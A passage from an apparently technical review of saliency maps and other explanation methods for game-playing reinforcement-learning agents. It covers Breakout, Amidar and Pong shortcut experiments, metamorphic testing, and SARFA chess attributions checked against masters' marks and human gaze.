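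If the agent is responding to the tunnel itself, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the saliency on the tunnel weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern around the tunnel still differed from the original. The pattern also changed when they reflected the bricks, either alone or with the ball and paddle. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location, and that the tunnel had happened to form in the right place.

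The result counts against the claim that this agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. It is weaker evidence about the map, because the researchers measured saliency and not where the ball went. Foley and colleagues had measured where the ball went with other agents. For every brick, they removed the rest of its column so that one hit would complete a tunnel, then timed how long the agent took to hit it, over 30 trials. An agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and one trained for 50 million steps tended to send it to the centre column. Neither adjusted its aim to suit the board. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) also report an agent that cleared one central column very quickly and most other bricks much more slowly.

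Those agents were trained with PPO, a different algorithm, so their behaviour does not prove that the A2C agent favoured one column. But if it did, a map that highlights a tunnel on one side and not on the other would accurately describe its policy. The error would be the viewer's inference of a general strategy from one tunnel.

### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which would surprise most people who know the game. This may be because the game runs the same way every time, so the score indicates how far the agent is along a memorised route. The claim to test was that the agent uses the score as a guide to the board.

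Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, ran 50 games of up to 1,000 steps for each, and compared reward and saliency with those of the normal game. The table gives the correlation between the difference in reward and the difference in saliency for the object maps.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
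| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Fixed for the whole game at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

Reward differed from normal in all four cases, usually because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly damaged its play. Yet the saliency of the score hardly changed. Even the strongest correlation in the table accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation.

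The paper's text says the correlations are insignificant for all but one change, but its table shows only the correlation for the fixed score as insignificant. This discrepancy matters little, because the p-values appear to come from a calculation that treats 1,000 steps as independent, and successive steps of a game are not. When the agent died early, the researchers also carried the last reward forward and set saliency to zero, which by itself would tend to create some correlation.

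Atrey and colleagues conclude from this result that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar maps went with very different play. That is true, but the maps were right to highlight the score. Altering the score display made the Amidar agent play worse, so its actions depended on the display. An Amidar player who objected to the highlighted score would therefore have caught a real shortcut. In Pac-Man, where Huber and colleagues also found the score highlighted, it may have affected only the agent's estimate of how well it would do. It is also not obvious that scrambling the score should make it less salient, since an agent that relies on the display may react just as strongly when something covers a wrong number as when it covers a right one.

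The experiment does not show how the agent used the score. The agent may have looked up its next move from the number, as hypothesized, or unfamiliar digits may have disrupted the network.

### The enemies in Amidar

Enemies in Amidar looked brighter on the saliency maps when they were near the player. Human players watch nearby enemies most closely, so the obvious reading was that the agent had learned to notice and avoid them.

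The researchers first checked whether the impression was correct. Across 1,000 frames of one game, they compared each of the five enemies' distance from the player with its saliency on the object maps. For three enemies there was almost no relationship. (The printed correlation for one of these is −0.298, but its p-value of 0.35 fits −0.030, so −0.298 is probably a misprint.) One enemy was somewhat more salient when close (a correlation of −0.275), and another was slightly more salient when far away (0.119). The researchers then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. The correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was distinguishable from zero.

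The perturbation maps support the viewers' impressions a little more. In the ordinary game, all five enemies were more salient on these maps when they were closer, with correlations between −0.191 and −0.320. Atrey and colleagues describe this as a lack of correlation, but "weak correlation" is more accurate, since distance accounted for 4 to 10% of the variation in saliency. The correlation mostly disappeared when they moved the enemies. Only one enemy still showed a small effect in the expected direction, at −0.126. So the viewers may have noticed a real pattern on some maps but been wrong about its cause.

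Here too, the mismatch with expert expectations may come from the policy rather than the saliency map. Enemies in Amidar appear to travel in fixed loops. Tosch and colleagues tested agents against enemies that moved at random or chased the player on sight, and concluded that the agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. One agent did surprisingly well when the enemies started close to it, but only because it began by using up its jumps, which carry the player past enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies kept to their usual loops. An agent that relies on memorised paths has little need to know how far away an enemy is, so a saliency map on which distance makes little difference could be faithful to its policy.

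The moved enemies also stood in places where the agent would never have seen them at that moment of the game. Editing the state therefore does not entirely avoid the problem with blurred pixels, even though the game drew the picture by its own rules.

### Separating a bad map from a bad reading

Atrey and colleagues assume that a learned representation is fixed, so its saliency should stay much the same when the game changes in ways that preserve the concept. This holds only if the policy treats the two situations as equivalent, which is often what is in question. If saliency changes when the tunnel in Breakout moves, the saliency map may be unreliable, the policy may treat left and right differently, or the change may have altered something else that affects the agent's behavior.

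Recording behaviour alongside saliency helps to tell whether a lopsided saliency map reflects the policy or a fault in the method. If an experimenter reflects the Breakout board and the agent still sends the ball to the same side, the policy is lopsided, and a lopsided map is no evidence against the method. If the agent instead aims equally well at both tunnels but the map highlights only one, the map is more likely to be at fault. Atrey and colleagues measured reward in the score experiment but reported no such check for the tunnel or the enemies. Their evidence is therefore stronger against the usual interpretations of saliency maps than against the maps themselves. It supports their recommendation to use maps to find hypotheses and to rely on other evidence for explanations.

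They tested two games and one training algorithm, and called their choice of agent arbitrary because they were mainly demonstrating a method. Other agents could well behave differently. Beylier and colleagues found the same differences in saliency between algorithms in all four Atari games they studied, including Breakout. Agents trained with the same algorithm can also differ. *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a measure of how similarly such agents act under an intervention when their training differed only in incidental details, such as the order of the data.

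The narrow choice of games is typical of the field. Saulières notes that most experiments with saliency maps use Atari, and still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. Researchers can now alter these games in more ways. For example, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, exposed failures in trained agents by swapping colours and changing rewards.

### Testing rules instead of pictures

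Software testers have a general form for this kind of experiment. A metamorphic relation states how a program's output should change when its input changes in a given way, which is useful when nobody can specify the correct output itself. It is hard to define what makes a picture a cat, but a program that recognises a cat should still recognise it after someone rotates the picture. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, write the relation for a program P and inputs x and y as

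rᵢ(x, y) ⟹ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

If the inputs are related by rᵢ, the outputs must be related by rₒ. A violation shows that the program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass. The tunnel test has this form, with two brick patterns as inputs and the saliency as output.

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an agent's actions in a method called LEGIBLE. The method first runs the policy for 600 episodes and extracts rules that describe its choices. LIME, an attribution method, scores the features, and the rule-learning program favours rules that use important ones. A positive rule describes an action the policy takes, and a negative rule describes one it avoids, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" in Pac-Man. The researchers kept only rules that were at least 90% accurate and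 applied in at least 1% of cases.

Next, people supply domain knowledge as metamorphic relations. In Pac-Man, rotating the situation by 90 degrees should rotate the correct action too, so the rule about north also yields rules about east, south and west. In the driving tasks, a rule about changing to the left lane also yields one about changing to the right lane, and a rule about one nearby vehicle extends to others.

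LEGIBLE then reruns the policy with each extended set of rules, making it take or avoid the actions they specify. If the average reward rises significantly, the policy had evidently learned something useful in one situation but failed to apply it in equivalent ones. Unlike a judgement that an explanation looks sensible, this test can contradict the expert, because a mistaken relation will usually not improve the reward.

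Tappler and colleagues tested policies in six Pac-Man levels and five driving environments, with five trained policies in each, and found weaknesses in all eleven. The clearest weakness was that policies had learned not to walk north into a wall when there was no food that way, but their rules for other directions also depended on conditions such as where the nearest food was. Walking into a wall wastes a step and loses a point. Someone watching a few good games would probably not notice this weakness, and a saliency map that highlighted the walls would have looked reasonable.

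Between 5 and 16% of the extended rule sets revealed a weakness, depending on the environment. The paper's text puts the upper figure at 24%, but its tables give that number for a comparison method. Blocking or forcing actions at random revealed a weakness in at most 2% of attempts in Pac-Man and 9% in driving. Randomly generated rules did worse than the expert relations in eight environments but better in three driving tasks, where they found weaknesses in 14, 20 and 24% of attempts, compared with 5, 12 and 16% for the expert ones. The significance threshold would also flag up to 5% of rule sets that made no difference, so the lowest of these results may be due to chance. Domain knowledge helped most in Pac-Man, where the symmetry is nearly exact.

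Combining the useful rule sets raised the average reward in every environment, though only marginally at the road intersection. In one highway task, the average reward rose from 48.1 to 193.8, while doubling the training time raised it only to 74.3. In Pac-Man, extra training made almost no difference, so more training alone was unlikely to have corrected these weaknesses.

Tappler and colleagues also used the rules to explain why agents trained with PPO chased ghosts recklessly. Pac-Man can eat a ghost only for a short time after swallowing a capsule, when the ghost is "scared". On the small level, features about ghosts appeared about as often in the rules of PPO agents as in those of DQN agents (ratios of 0.78 and 0.82), but features about whether a ghost was scared appeared much less often (0.21 against 0.60). This fits the reckless chasing, but the researchers proposed the explanation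 after seeing the behaviour, as happened with most of the claims in the saliency survey. LEGIBLE's own test was little help in checking the explanation, because enforcing rules does not work well with PPO. Nobody reports changing a ghost from scared to dangerous in front of these agents to see whether they turned away.

Although Tappler and colleagues describe their work as the first metamorphic testing for reinforcement learning, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) had already used metamorphic relations to test learned policies in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*. As *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) summarises their idea, a policy has a bug if it does worse in a situation that is easier than one it handles well. They tried this on three Atari-like games by making obstacles easier to avoid. Their test changes the situation the agent faces, while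 LEGIBLE changes what the agent does in it.

LEGIBLE needs inputs with known meanings, such as "wall to the north", so it could not work directly on the pixels that the Breakout agents saw. It also counts something as a weakness only if correcting it earns more reward. If the reward is badly chosen, a rule that made the agent behave as its designers intended could lower the score, and LEGIBLE would not detect the flaw.

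## Pong: an expected saliency map over a mistaken policy

Inputs with known meanings, which LEGIBLE needs, also helped researchers find a hidden flaw in agents that play Pong. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and a miss gives the opponent a point. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so scores (the agent's points minus its opponent's) range from −21 to 21.

The game's built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle, recorded at every tenth frame of 100,000 frames of random play. The correlation may be lower in skilled play, when the ball sometimes outruns the opponent, but an agent that keeps its paddle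 level with the opponent's will usually be level with the ball too. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent the more reliable cue.

This shortcut does not hurt the agent's performance in the unmodified game, because the opponent never behaves differently. But it is a policy error if the agent was supposed to learn to return a ball.

### Reading the flaw in a decision tree

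Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut with agents they call SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck forces a model to base its output on quantities that people have named. A SCoBot works in three stages:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. Fixed functions compute relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
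3. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, picks the action.

Decision trees are hard to train directly from reward, so the researchers first trained a small neural network and then converted it into a tree. The tree itself plays the game, so its questions accurately show how the agent gets from the list of objects to an action. In a skiing game, for example, one agent turned right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away.

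In Pong, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, which would seem odd to anyone who has played the game. The researchers then examined the opponent's movement more closely and found the correlation.

To correct the flaw, they removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. The researchers also mention removing only the distance between the paddles, but the agents they tested received no information about the opponent. The narrower correction might not have worked, because the opponent's height would still have been an input and a neural network can compute the distance from the two paddles' heights. When the researchers removed all the relations, agents that kept their neural networks did noticeably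 worse in only one game out of nine.

Removing the opponent also prevents the agent from aiming away from the opponent's paddle, which is a legitimate use of the opponent's position. This didn't matter much in Pong, where steep shots are hard for the opponent to reach wherever its paddle is. The researchers also tried an extra reward for staying level with the ball, and report that agents trained with this reward did not rely on the opponent.

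### Maps of ordinary agents

Most Pong agents see only pixels and have no decision tree to read. Delfosse and colleagues made saliency maps for agents trained with PPO and DQN, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the three things a good player watches. Greydanus and colleagues had also interpreted saliency maps of a Pong agent in 2018, but they did not test whether the agent needed the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

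The test used a version of the game called NoEnemy, in which the opponent is invisible but still plays. The pixel-based agents had averaged 16.4 in the normal game. In NoEnemy, both they and the SCoBots that had trained with the opponent in view did about as badly as random play, which averages −20.7.

An agent might play badly against an invisible opponent simply because the screen looks unfamiliar, so hiding the opponent is not an ideal test. A second version, LazyEnemy, keeps everything visible, but the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent has hit it. Like the semantics-preserving interventions of Atrey and colleagues, this preserves the objects and their roles, but it breaks the link between the opponent's vertical position and the ball's when the agent needs it.

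Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran LazyEnemy with agents trained by six algorithms, and also had people play it. To compare games with different scoring, they measure how much of a player's lead over random play is gained or lost:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Here M is the player's score in the original game, R is the score of random play, and the primes mark the altered game. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for the Pong scores, with random play scoring −20.6 in both versions.

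| Player | Original Pong | LazyEnemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Agents that learn from images often learn the shortcut, but not always. Agents trained with five of the six algorithms lost most of their lead, while the small drop for IMPALA's agents was within the measurement's uncertainty. Agents that saw only the outlines or pixels of objects, with the background removed, also kept most of their skill, with scores falling from 18 or 19 to 12.

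### Why the altered games are easier

LazyEnemy belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variants of 33 Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari creates the variants by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. For LazyEnemy, it reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to what it was a moment earlier.

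Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions of their games, where a drop in score is difficult to interpret because a sound policy might also struggle. If the change makes the game easier for anyone who plays it as intended, difficulty can't explain the drop. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose mostly simplifications. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and they stopped all the cars. The DQN agents' score fell from 27 crossings to none, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35.

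Across 32 variants of 17 games, every type of agent lost performance overall. IMPALA still scored above expert human level on average, but its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games compared directly. The other pixel-based agents generally lost more. SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, about 20%. Blüml and colleagues conclude that an agent's architecture matters more than its training algorithm. That conclusion is hard to assess because they describe the PPO agents' network in two incompatible ways, once as the standard design and once as similar to IMPALA's.

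To check that the variants were easier, they recruited people online and kept the data of 128 who had played properly. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and one variant for another 15. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

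This is useful evidence, but everyone played the variant last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The sample instructions for Freeway also told players that the cars would be stopped, while the agents had no warning. In Pong, people lost badly in both versions, and the uncertainty ranges of their two scores overlap widely. LazyEnemy's design is a better reason to consider it easier, because an opponent that stands still for half of each rally has less time to get into position.

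Even when a variant is clearly easier, a drop in score does not always mean that the agent used a shortcut. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo is meant to climb to her captive joey, removing the monkeys and coconuts cut the PPO agents' score from 13,525 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor punching monkeys, because this earns more than the rescue. The reward was badly chosen, and the variant removed the agents' main source of points. In Breakout, colouring the paddle and ball red cut the PPO agents' score from 391 to 4, probably because the network no longer recognised them. The case for a shortcut in Pong is stronger because LazyEnemy breaks one correlation and leaves the appearance of the objects unchanged.

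### A relevant object used in the wrong way

As with the cart's battery gauge, a high score for the opponent's paddle does not show how the policy uses it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a Pong agent moves its paddle towards the height

target = w × (ball's height) + (1 − w) × (opponent's height)

In normal play the two heights are almost equal, so the agent earns about the same reward with any value of w between 0 and 1. But if the opponent stops 40 pixels above the ball, an agent with w = 0.9 aims 4 pixels too high, and its paddle, which is 16 pixels tall, still reaches the ball. With w = 0.3 the agent aims 28 pixels too high and misses.

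Blurring the ball or the opponent changes the output of both agents, so both maps highlight both objects. The opponent would be brighter on the second agent's map, but a viewer doesn't know how bright it should be. Good players also watch the opponent, to see where to aim. The opponent's paddle has a role in the game, unlike the hint pixels in Breakout, so a viewer who checks only whether the highlighted objects are relevant will approve of the map.

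Delfosse and colleagues say that their results call into question both the faithfulness of such maps and their level of detail. The criticism about detail is well founded, but the one about faithfulness is less certain, because the maps correctly showed that the agents depended on the opponent. A map can be faithful and plausible and still give false reassurance. The researchers judged the maps themselves and did not ask Pong players to rate them, so the example shows that false reassurance can happen but not how often.

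### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers give some idea of how well people do when they don't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as one with no meaningful connection to how the data arise, and note that deciding which signals are spurious takes domain expertise. By that definition, only one way of using the opponent's paddle is spurious, not the paddle itself, so the flaw in Pong is harder to recognise than a classifier's reliance on a hospital tag.

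The participants who had not been warned gave flawed classifiers a median rating of 4 out of 5 when they saw only the predictions, and 3 with each kind of explanation. With saliency maps, they gave normal classifiers a median of 4. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious about flawed models, but not enough to reject them.

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a model relies on a visible cue to look at attributions for images that contain the cue. This would not have been enough in Pong, because the opponent is in every frame and the maps already highlighted it. A viewer also had to suspect that the agent was using the opponent to locate the ball, and then test this by changing the opponent's behaviour.

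*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply from the same year, argues that saliency maps contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. The researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 sound classifiers for each planted cue. They then trained another program to distinguish flawed from sound classifiers using their explanations, and tested it on 60 classifiers it had not seen. With saliency maps for pictures of simple 3D scenes, it was right at least 98% of the time, even when the images did not contain the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. For pictures of flat shapes, its overall accuracy was between 72 and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

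The reply also criticises how Adebayo and colleagues compared maps. They had imitated a user who doesn't suspect the cue by measuring how similar the maps of flawed and normal classifiers were on images without it, and they took high similarity to mean that the user would notice nothing. In a simulation for the reply, this measure gave 0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for random noise, so it barely distinguished a perfect explanation from a useless one. This weakens their similarity results but not their study with people. The reply's detector learned from dozens of classifiers with the flaw it was meant to detect. Building such a collection requires already knowing about the flaw, so the detector is little help to someone who has one agent and doesn't suspect a flaw.

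### What inspection required

The SCoBots exposed a flaw that nobody had suspected. The researchers applied a general list of relations to all the objects and read which ones the tree used, without telling the system to check whether the agent was copying its opponent. An expert can judge the rule "moves up or down according to the distance between the paddles" much more easily than a bright patch on the opponent in a saliency map.

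This depended on a reliable list of objects, which the researchers took from the game's memory. That source gives almost perfect positions but is not available for a camera image of a real scene. They also tested a less reliable extractor, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, and the agents learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. However, those agents still used neural networks, so the test does not show that a decision tree trained on noisy objects would play as well or be as easy to read.

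The approach also depended on people choosing suitable concepts. A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it can't easily represent a distance that isn't on its list of concepts. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of the nine games. If the list had left out the distance between objects, the Pong tree might have needed many separate tests of the two paddles' heights, and the shortcut would have been harder to spot. The researchers acknowledge that their concepts do not cover mazes, which matter in Ms. Pac-Man. Experts can also remove concepts they consider unimportant before training, which may prevent a flaw but could also build an expert's mistaken idea of the game into the agent.

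A SCoBot's tree also explains only that SCoBot. A pixel-based agent trained on the same game has a different network and may have learned something else. The tree gave the researchers a good hypothesis about the other agents, but the evidence came from hiding or stopping the opponent. The hypothesis held up well for DQN and PPO. IMPALA's agents lost little performance when the opponent stood still, so rejecting them because of the SCoBot's tree would probably have been a mistake.

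## Chess masters' marks and players' gaze as reference answers

The researchers who judged the Pong maps relied on their own sense of what a good player watches. Others have collected that knowledge in advance, so that a program can score any explanation against it. One group asked strong chess players to mark the pieces that matter in a position. Another used recordings of where people look while playing Atari games. Reference answers like these make explanation methods easier to compare, but they still measure plausibility, and they can reveal a flawed policy only if they cover situations where the policy goes wrong.

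### Scoring the pieces on a chessboard

In *Explain Your Move* (2019), Puri, Verma and colleagues introduced SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), a perturbation method. They wanted to understand the moves of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, but found that existing methods missed important pieces or highlighted irrelevant ones (*Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, 2020).

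In their main example, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and rook. A white knight protects the bishop, so the move would fail without the knight. The white queen is irrelevant to the move, but a method that removes one piece at a time and measures the change in the action value will highlight the queen, because White is much worse off without it whatever the next move is.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, had proposed a method of this kind for Atari games, which they also tried out on people watching Pac-Man. They painted over an object with the background colour and took the difference

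S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

Here â is the chosen action, s is the original state and s′ is the state without the object. A positive difference means the object is expected to bring reward, and a negative difference means it is a threat.

SARFA replaces this difference with two quantities. Specificity is about whether removing the piece hurts the chosen move more than the other moves. To measure it, Puri and colleagues convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and take the drop in the chosen move's share:

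P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Relevance is about whether the removal leaves the other moves alone. For this they compute the shares again without the chosen move, call them R, and measure how much they change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes:

D = Σ R(s′, a) ln [R(s′, a) / R(s, a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

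S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose a position has three legal moves, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the engine plays the first. The table shows what happens when an experimenter removes one of three pieces.

| Piece removed | New Q-values | Q-difference | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 0, −1, −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

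The Q-difference is the same for the queen and the knight, while SARFA scores the knight higher. The squared score of Greydanus and colleagues does even worse if Q-values replace logits, giving 6 for the queen and 2 for the knight.

The method does less well with the pawn, which stands for a black pawn in the original example whose removal makes a different bishop move more attractive. Puri and colleagues say such a piece should not be salient, but here it scores nearly as high as the knight. The relevance term has little effect because there are only two other moves, and the one that improved was already the better of them. It can have more effect in a real game. If 29 other moves were equally good and one became overwhelmingly better, K would fall to about 0.23. A chess player might also disagree that the pawn should not be salient, since it helps to explain why the engine preferred one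 bishop move to the other.

The score also depends on the units of the Q-values. Dividing them all by ten would not change the engine's choice in any of these positions, but it would reduce the knight's score from 0.62 to 0.09.

Puri and colleagues list other limits. Removing pieces can't show that an empty square matters, although an open line is often the reason for a chess move. The method never removes a king, because the position would be illegal. It also tests one piece at a time, so if two rooks guard the same square, removing either may change nothing and both may get a low score. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) makes the more basic objection that it isn't obvious how to alter a chess position while keeping it close to the original. Removing a queen, for example, changes the game substantially.

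### The masters' marks

To compare the methods automatically, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200, roughly master strength, marked the pieces that were important for playing that move. A piece counted as important if at least two of the three marked it.

A saliency map gives each piece a score, so listing the important pieces requires a threshold. A low threshold finds most of the marked pieces but also includes many others. A ROC curve plots the share of marked pieces found against the share of unmarked pieces wrongly included, for every threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. SARFA's area was 0.92, which means a randomly chosen marked piece would outscore a randomly chosen unmarked one about 92% of the time. Its curve was better than those of the two older methods.

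The researchers also tried each half of the formula alone and other ways of combining the halves, such as the ordinary average. They report that the harmonic mean produced the most accurate maps, with accuracy measured by agreement with the three players. Judging formulas this way favours those whose maps people find convincing, the same problem that Huber and colleagues warned about with hand-adjusted settings.

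In a robustness check, the researchers removed a random piece that the players had left unmarked and, in a second version, a piece that SARFA had scored as unimportant. The area stayed at 0.92 both times. SARFA's agreement with the players is therefore fairly stable, but a stable map could still misrepresent the engine.

### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

Puri and colleagues then tested whether the maps help people. Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve fifteen puzzles at about their own level. Each puzzle came with no map or with a map from one of the three methods.

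| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players with SARFA maps solved more puzzles, and faster. The paper describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better" than no map, but its table contradicts this, since players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took longer. The introduction's figures for SARFA, solving nearly 25% more accurately and 31% faster than existing approaches, don't follow from the table either. The paper reports no uncertainty for any result. The gap of about 16 percentage points between SARFA and no map is large enough to be interesting, but it would be good to see it replicated.

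Even if the result holds up, the study measured only how good the maps are as hints. Each map explained the engine's move, which was also the puzzle's solution, so a map that highlighted the right pieces revealed part of the answer. A chess teacher could draw a good map for these puzzles without consulting the engine. The older methods' poor results also fit this reading, because a hint that points to the wrong pieces is worse than no hint.

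### Why the chess key cannot detect errors

The agent explained in these experiments was Stockfish 10, which searches ahead through possible moves and evaluates positions with a heuristic. It is not a learned policy, so the dataset contains no information about the errors a learned policy makes. The experiments are still a fair test of whether SARFA works on any agent that supplies Q-values, and an appendix shows a few maps for a learned agent.

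The players also marked what matters for the correct move. Nobody asked them what Stockfish had used, and they could not have known. Huber and colleagues state that the comparison measures whether the maps match human reasoning, not whether they are faithful to the agent's reasoning. A search program may reject a reply because of a variation that no human would consider, and a faithful map would score lower for showing it.

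More importantly, every puzzle had a right answer, and the maps explained an engine that is very good at finding it. Of the four outcomes described earlier, the data can show how often a sound decision gets a plausible map, but not how often a bad decision gets an implausible one. A method whose maps always highlighted the pieces in the best tactic would get a perfect score even if the agent played a different move.

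Learned chess networks sometimes contain good information but still choose a bad move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network that chooses moves in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, without its usual search. They read off the move the network would play if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move, but the final output was a different one.

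They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and measured each square's effect on the odds of the correct move by replacing the network's internal representation of that square with its representation from a slightly altered position. Squares that belonged to later moves of the winning line still had an unusually large effect. In 97% of the puzzles, the part of the network that predicts the result even rated the position after the correct move higher. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers reduced the network's bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

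When the network plays a worse move, an attribution for the correct move could still match the masters' marks very well. An attribution for the move it played might look odd, but the chess dataset has no marks to compare it with, because the masters marked only the pieces that explain the correct moves. Reference answers for detecting errors would need to cover positions that the agent gets wrong and, ideally, include the experts' account of what it overlooked.

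Tests that don't use human reference answers give SARFA some support. In the insertion tests of Huber and colleagues, SARFA was the best at identifying what mattered for the choice of action in three of the four Atari games when the screen was blacked out. On Pac-Man it scored 1.70, compared with 0.06 for maps of random numbers. When random noise hid the screen instead, SARFA scored −0.74, below the random maps' −0.22. A version of SARFA that blurs the screen scored well with noise and poorly with black.

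### Reconstructing the agent's action

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) use the agent's own action as the reference answer in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if an attribution explains a decision, it should be possible to work out the decision from the attribution without a person interpreting it.

Their method counts each feature as a vote for the action to which it contributes most, and the action with the most votes is the reconstructed action. If three pellets to the west of Pac-Man contribute most to "go west" and one to the north contributes most to "go north", the reconstructed action is "go west". Their agreement score is the share of states in which the reconstructed action matches the agent's. Because the reference answer is the agent's own action, the test works equally well on good and bad moves.

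Some domain knowledge still enters through what they call reachability. In Pac-Man, either only features within a certain distance vote, or the votes of nearer features get more weight, since a pellet on the far side of the maze should have little influence on the next step. They checked this assumption by altering all features at a given distance, and found that altering distant ones rarely changed the agent's action.

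When nearer pellets counted for more, simple occlusion reached an agreement of 0.68 and SARFA 0.65 on a simplified Pac-Man whose input lists the position of every object. Three gradient methods scored between 0.27 and 0.29, barely better than guessing among four directions. On Atari games with images as input, no method scored above 0.33 with the same weighting, or 0.46 with a distance limit. Chen and colleagues also noticed that SARFA became less reliable near the end of a game, when few pellets were left. It then linked nearby pellets to directions the agent did not take, which the researchers could not fully explain.

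They also used the method to compare agents at different stages of training, without needing to know the best move. An agent that had never won a game already matched well-trained agents on votes from ghosts, which suggests that it learned to survive before it learned to collect food.

However, a high agreement score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Suppose an attribution divides each action's value equally among all the features. Every feature then votes for the highest-valued action, which is the one the agent takes, so agreement is 100% even though the attribution contains no information about which features mattered. A low score is also ambiguous, because a majority vote may be too crude to describe how a policy weighs one ghost against ten pellets, but the score is still more useful for rejecting attributions than for confirming them.

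### Comparing saliency with human gaze

Marking pieces takes experts' time and depends on what they can put into words. Eye tracking avoids both problems and provides a reference for ordinary play as well as puzzles. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the saliency maps of Atari agents with human gaze in Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest.

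The gaze data came from Atari-HEAD, a public dataset of people playing Atari games in front of an eye tracker. The game advanced almost frame by frame to give players time to look, because their eye movements are rushed and inaccurate at normal speed. Guo and colleagues call the players experts and report scores about 35 times higher than the human scores in earlier research on these agents. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same data as amateur play. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the players scored extremely well but on a slowed-down game. Their gaze may differ from that of someone who has mastered the game at full speed.

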